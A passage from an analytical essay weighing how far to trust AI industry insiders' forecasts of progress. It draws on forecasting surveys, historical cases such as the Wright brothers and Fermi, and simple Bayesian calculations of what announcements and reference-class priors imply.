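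A larger survey supports that exception. AI Futures Project reports that respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey overestimated the year-end SWE-bench score, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. This pattern is the reverse of what the critics suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Most respondents were not laboratory staff, though, and in other years forecasters underestimated benchmark progress.

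The last column has too few entries to test anything. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs in one to five years, so his prediction can't be proved wrong before 2030. Hanania's question about the missing job losses is a fair challenge to anyone who expected them by now, but few insiders had publicly given a date that early.

### Dates still to come

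In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI systems to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel prizewinners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Since before 2012, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

In a newer forecast, 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (*AI #191*). Mowshowitz, who doesn't work at a laboratory, thinks the share should be over 95%. The 58% is the share of staff who expect the discovery, not the probability they assign to it. If every employee thought the chance was 58%, all of them would expect the discovery, and the share would be 100%.

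OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 has the same weakness as the intern target. The company describes a system that advances research on deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, under human supervision. OpenAI has not said how often the system must succeed or who besides OpenAI will judge whether it does, though it could still settle both before the deadline.

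## How far the record justifies discounting AI insiders

The laboratories' record is mixed and incomplete, but some critics think it is bad enough to justify discounting insiders' predictions. In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that people, especially journalists and policymakers, should stop deferring to industry insiders about the future of technology.

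They were reacting to a sudden change in what industry leaders said. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, those leaders assured the public that AI would keep improving for years through model scaling, or training ever larger models on more data with more computing power. In late 2024, news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and probably the best-known advocate of scaling, said that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. Much of the industry turned to inference scaling, which lets a model compute for longer before it answers.

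### The case for a discount

Narayanan and colleagues say that industry leaders have a poor record of predicting AI, but their main example is self-driving cars, where the record is worst. They also say that a systematic analysis of prominent insiders' predictions over the previous ten years would be interesting, so they did not have one to rely on. Their better arguments are about why insiders should have little advantage.

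One reason to discount AI insiders' forecasts is that technical expertise doesn't help much in making them. Universities have as much of it as companies do, and most AI forecasts are crude extensions of trends, which anyone can make. The pace of AI also depends on business and society, such as whether scaling makes commercial sense or whether the public will tolerate experiments on its roads. Technologists tend to overrate the technical side, which makes them overconfident.

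Another reason to discount insiders is that they have a commercial interest in what they predict. Sutskever had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money. By late 2024 he was running a start-up with much less capital than its rivals, and had to convince investors that it could still compete. This may explain why he changed his mind about scaling, but a commercial motive can be found for almost anything a founder says. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more telling, such as Mark Zuckerberg's admission that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected.

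The insiders' change of story is weaker evidence of ignorance than Narayanan and colleagues suggest. They write that it was based on very little new information, but the companies had just had trouble with their own models, and forecasters who learn something should change their forecasts. The new approach also produced results. Seven months after the essay appeared, systems that reason at length before answering reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. But Narayanan and colleagues had predicted rapid short-term gains from inference scaling, mainly on problems with clear answers, so in this case outsiders with public evidence foresaw about as much as the insiders did.

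### Breakthroughs that insiders thought were distant

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky points to errors in the other direction. He recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They achieved it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

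Wilbur Wright himself is the source of the story about his 1901 prediction, but he told it seven years later. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* gives the text of a speech he made in Paris in November 1908, in which he confessed to saying "that men would not fly for 50 years". Elsewhere he remembered predicting that people would fly one day, but not within the brothers' lifetimes, and Orville later remembered the prediction as a thousand years. The versions agree that Wilbur was discouraged in 1901, but the number of years is unreliable.

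Wilbur Wright also told his audience in Paris that the mistake had shocked him into giving up prediction, which was not quite true. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of January 1, 1908, he held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He noted with satisfaction that two years had passed since three aviators working in France predicted that someone there would surpass the Wrights within three months. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. Wright was probably too pessimistic about his rivals, though it is debatable how independent their work was. He was also trying to sell his aeroplane, so it suited him to think that competitors were years behind, which suggests that commercial interest can make insiders' predictions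 too late as well as too early.

Insiders therefore erred in both directions about the same technology, and at least one outsider did worse. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* recounts how the newspaper suggested in October 1903, 69 days before the Wrights flew, that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop.

The Fermi story is weaker evidence. Its usual source is the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection of a conversation in early 1939, in which Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. That was a poor forecast in hindsight, with a Brier score of 0.81, but one surprise doesn't show that Fermi was badly calibrated. Yudkowsky believes Fermi also said in 1940 that useful energy from fission was fifty years away, but admits he didn't keep the citation.

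Yudkowsky chose these cases because they are striking, so they don't show how often insiders are too pessimistic. He points out that people also said "fifty years" when flight really was decades away, and he doesn't claim that the phrase usually means two. He thinks people give such answers when they can't see how to do something, which may still be true shortly before someone succeeds. Breakthroughs also depend on what the best-informed people know, so an average researcher's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to their timing.

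Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of famous AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concludes that people can rarely predict the timing of a breakthrough confidently more than a year or two ahead. This is a reason not to feel reassured when an insider says AGI is distant, but it is an equally strong reason to doubt an insider who confidently predicts it in three years.

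### What past AI hype can support

The best-known argument for a discount is that AI has been overhyped repeatedly, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic too. Muehlhauser's history of those episodes gives this argument less support than one might expect. Only one of the two waves of hype he examined was mainly about human-level AI, and many researchers learned from its failure. By 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, was saying that AI would take "five to 500 years" and needed conceptual breakthroughs first. One period of overprediction, among people who mostly knew one another, is a small sample for judging today's researchers.

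Muehlhauser also read early critics of AI to see whether he would have believed them at the time. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser was unconvinced, because Taube never explained why the same theorem wouldn't rule out intelligence in human brains. He found Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though AI researchers barely responded to it. Both men were sceptical outsiders, so someone who trusted outsiders on principle would have accepted Taube's argument along with Dreyfus's. Readers had to assess the arguments themselves to tell which critique was better.

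Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people use the phrase "outside view" too loosely. It originally meant setting aside the details of a case and starting from how similar cases turned out, but people now also use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging opinions or correcting for a suspected bias. He objects that evidence for the original method doesn't support all the others, and recommends that people say which one they are using. For example, discounting a forecast because insiders always predict too early is a correction for bias, while the observation that AI research has gone seventy years without producing AGI is a base rate. Each needs its own evidence, and a forecaster who applies both may count the same failures twice.

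The argument may also affect people's forecasts less than they think. In a companion review of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) describes conversations in which he seemed to change people's minds about what past failed forecasts mean, but their own dates for human-level AI rarely changed much. He suspects that such considerations had never determined those dates, and that the same may be true of his own forecasts.

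### What an announcement does to the odds

Suppose that a breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving within three years. When it really is that near, insiders announce it 80% of the time, and when it isn't, they announce it 40% of the time. In 100 such situations, the breakthrough is near in ten, and insiders announce it in eight of them. In the other 90 it is not near, but insiders announce it in 36. An announcement is therefore correct in 8 cases out of 44:

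(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18.

The chance has risen from 10% (the prior) to about 18%. The ratio of the two announcement rates, here 80 to 40, determines how far it moves. The next table keeps the prior at 10% and changes the rates.

| Announce when near | Announce when not near | Chance after an announcement | Chance after silence | Announcements that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
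| 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 40% | 80% | 5% | 25% | 95% |

If insiders announce a breakthrough equally often whether or not it is near, a listener who gave it a 10% chance before the announcement has no reason to change that estimate. A poor record can therefore justify ignoring insiders, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimate because they spoke. Elon Musk's repeated forecasts of fully autonomous cars within about two years come close to this case.

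An insider's announcement that a breakthrough is near makes it less likely only if insiders are more inclined to say so when it is not near. That could happen if laboratories close to success kept quiet to protect their secrets, while those in difficulty made promises to attract investors. Such secrecy has a precedent in Fermi's chain reaction, which was kept secret during the war. But nobody has shown that AI companies behave this way, as anyone who thinks AGI less likely because a chief executive has predicted it must assume.

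The last column shows why a list of failed predictions proves little. Even when announcements are informative enough to nearly double the chance of success, 82% of them fail, compared with 90% when they are worthless. Distinguishing these rates reliably would take roughly a hundred or more independent announcements, far more than anyone has collected and scored for the laboratories.

If insiders often fail to recognise that a breakthrough is near, as Wright did in one of Yudkowsky's examples, the first rate falls. With rates of 80% and 40%, silence lowers the chance of a breakthrough from 10% to 4%. With both rates at 40%, the chance stays at 10% whether insiders stay silent or announce that a breakthrough is near. The examples therefore make insiders' scepticism less reassuring, but they do not make insiders' optimism more credible.

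Agreement among several insiders adds less evidence than it seems to. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance of coming, and a laboratory head would announce one 80% of the time when it is coming and 40% of the time when it is not, a single announcement raises the chance to 18%. Five independent announcements would raise it to 78%, but if four of the five heads were only repeating the fifth, it would stay at 18%. The heads of AI companies study the same trends, hire one another's staff and compete for the same investors, so the right figure is probably much closer to 18% than to 78%.

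### Where the prior comes from

The 10% in the example was invented. A real prior has to come from a reference class, and different classes give very different answers.

Someone who thinks AI resembles fusion will see AI research as a search that has gone on for 70 years, counting from the Dartmouth workshop, without succeeding. Under the rule from the history of fusion, a search that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/*x* chance of lasting until it is *x* years old. The chance that the search for AI ends within the next three years is then 3/73, or about 4%.

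Computing forecasts suggest a higher figure. About 80% of the innovations in computing and communications that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 came true by 2000. If such innovations have the same chance of arriving every year, the chance for any three years is

1 − 0.2^(3/33) ≈ 14%.

Recent AI forecasts can support an even higher estimate. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds of AI doing every task within 18 years. Assuming the same chance each year, as before, this implies an 11% chance within the first three. But many AI milestones have come sooner than forecasters expected. If the 18 years should be nine, the chance is about 21%.

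| Reference class | Prior for three years | After an announcement (rates of 80% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Long searches without success, such as fusion | 4% | 8% |
| Computing innovations listed in 1967 | 14% | 24% |
| The 2024 survey as it stands | 11% | 20% |
| The 2024 survey, if waits are half as long as forecast | 21% | 34% |

The announcement at most doubles the chance, while the choice of reference class changes it about fivefold. Much of the disagreement about whether to believe insiders is therefore about which past cases AI resembles.

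None of these classes fits AI well. Fusion researchers could try only a few very expensive machines, while AI researchers run many smaller experiments. The computing innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast were mostly particular products or uses of a technology that was already improving steadily, and AGI may need something new. The AI milestones that arrived earlier than predicted were mainly tests, which are easier to pass than real jobs are to do.

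Whether self-driving cars or computing is the better comparison for AI may depend partly on how much a system has to learn from its failures. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra describes Narayanan's view that some systems have to fail in real conditions before they can improve, so developers must wait for those failures, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects. To the extent that AGI has to learn this way in hospitals, courtrooms and factories, self-driving cars are a good comparison and forecasters should expect long delays. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI is targeting for 2028 may depend less on such failures, because much of its work is writing and running programs, so computing may be the better comparison for it.

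A listener could instead take the prior from a panel of experts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute chose people whom policymakers and business leaders would be most likely to consult. In 2026 the panel put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%, which implies about 5% over three years if the yearly chance is constant. But the panellists had surely heard the laboratory heads' predictions. If they took those predictions into account, a listener who raises the 5% because of them counts the same evidence twice. The 2024 survey has the same problem. The fusion and 1967 figures avoid it, but they leave out almost everything learned about AI since.

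### Unpublished results and private motives

Narayanan and colleagues accept that insiders may know things nobody else does, but think this puts them at most a few months ahead, because many companies are close to the frontier and some publish their models and methods. Such a lead matters little in a three-year forecast. They also recall that insiders had long hinted at what they knew about the dangers of AI. The whistleblowers who later came forward revealed new facts about OpenAI's procedures, but they were mostly speculating about the dangers themselves, like everyone else.

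Yudkowsky puts more weight on inside knowledge than Narayanan's group does, since he thinks only people who follow the leading project closely can see a breakthrough coming. But he expects even those people to see only a short way ahead, as when Fermi knew what was coming three months before the first chain reaction. Both views imply that insiders deserve the most attention when they predict the next few months. Sam Altman's forecast about programming contests, which drew on an unreleased model and covered less than a year, was largely right.

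Inside knowledge helps the public only if insiders report it honestly. Before late 2024, companies had trained larger models without releasing them. The models may have been disappointing, or the training may have run into technical problems that more work would fix. Either way, some leaders may have known of problems while assuring the public that scaling would continue.

Motives also differ within a company. In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader thought it reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. Another replied that the industry has an incentive to exaggerate because its promises can attract subsidies and government support. Both would give little weight to chief executives, but the second thought workers and technicians would be useful sources, especially off the record, though still biased.

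Researchers have less to gain from any one public statement, but they are not neutral. Many own shares in their employers, and some joined because they already expected AGI soon. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that after decades of being dismissed, many researchers consider hype an acceptable way to persuade the world that deep learning works. A confidential conversation would remove some of the incentive to exaggerate, but it would not correct for optimists being more likely to work on AI.

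### Correcting surveys and public statements

Surveys seem to need a smaller correction than public statements. The AI milestones that researchers forecast in 2016 came early about as often as late, so adding years to the forecasts would have made them worse. According to Alexander, only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range, when AI did not beat people at the video game Angry Birds as soon as they had expected.

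The best available figure for public statements is AI Impacts' estimate that they give dates about a decade earlier than surveys do. This is hard to apply to current predictions. Adding ten years to Demis Hassabis's latest estimate for AGI moves it from 2028–2029 to 2038–2039. But the statements AI Impacts studied typically put AI about 30 years away, so the correction could instead be proportional. If surveys would have given 40 years where the statements gave 30, the time Hassabis expects AGI to take should grow by a third, to about three to four years, which moves his date to 2029 or 2030. We can't tell from the evidence which method is right, because the database contains few predictions as short as his.

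The gap between the survey dates for every task and for every occupation is much larger than this correction. In the 2016 survey it was 77 years, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that researchers were producing numbers for something they couldn't estimate. One reader suggested a milder explanation, that the people asked about occupations had first dated the automation of several particular jobs and may have pushed the final date later to stay consistent. Either explanation is a reason not to treat the survey dates as precise. Muehlhauser thought that expert judgements gave some information about AI timelines, because the experts could have agreed that human-level AI was at least a century away but didn't. Still, his own 70% range in 2016 ran from 10 to 120 years.

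### Holding generalists to the same standard

Anyone who discounts insiders because of their record should treat generalists the same way. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI's test results more than the specialists did, though they were more accurate on climate technology. Their scepticism about AI capabilities over the next few years should therefore be discounted too.

The calculation for announcements also works for denials. Suppose generalists deny that a breakthrough is less than three years away in 95% of the cases where they are right and 90% of the cases where they are wrong. Their denial would lower a 10% chance only to 9.5%. Such forecasters would have an excellent record, because most breakthroughs are not near, but they would add almost nothing to the base rate. Their forecasts become useful when they change in response to evidence, so a superforecaster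 who moves from 2060 to 2047 tells the listener more than one who repeats 2060 every year.

The silence of large institutions, which once reassured Matthews, can be just as uninformative. If banks and insurers have little reason to predict AI, they will be equally silent whether it is near or far off.
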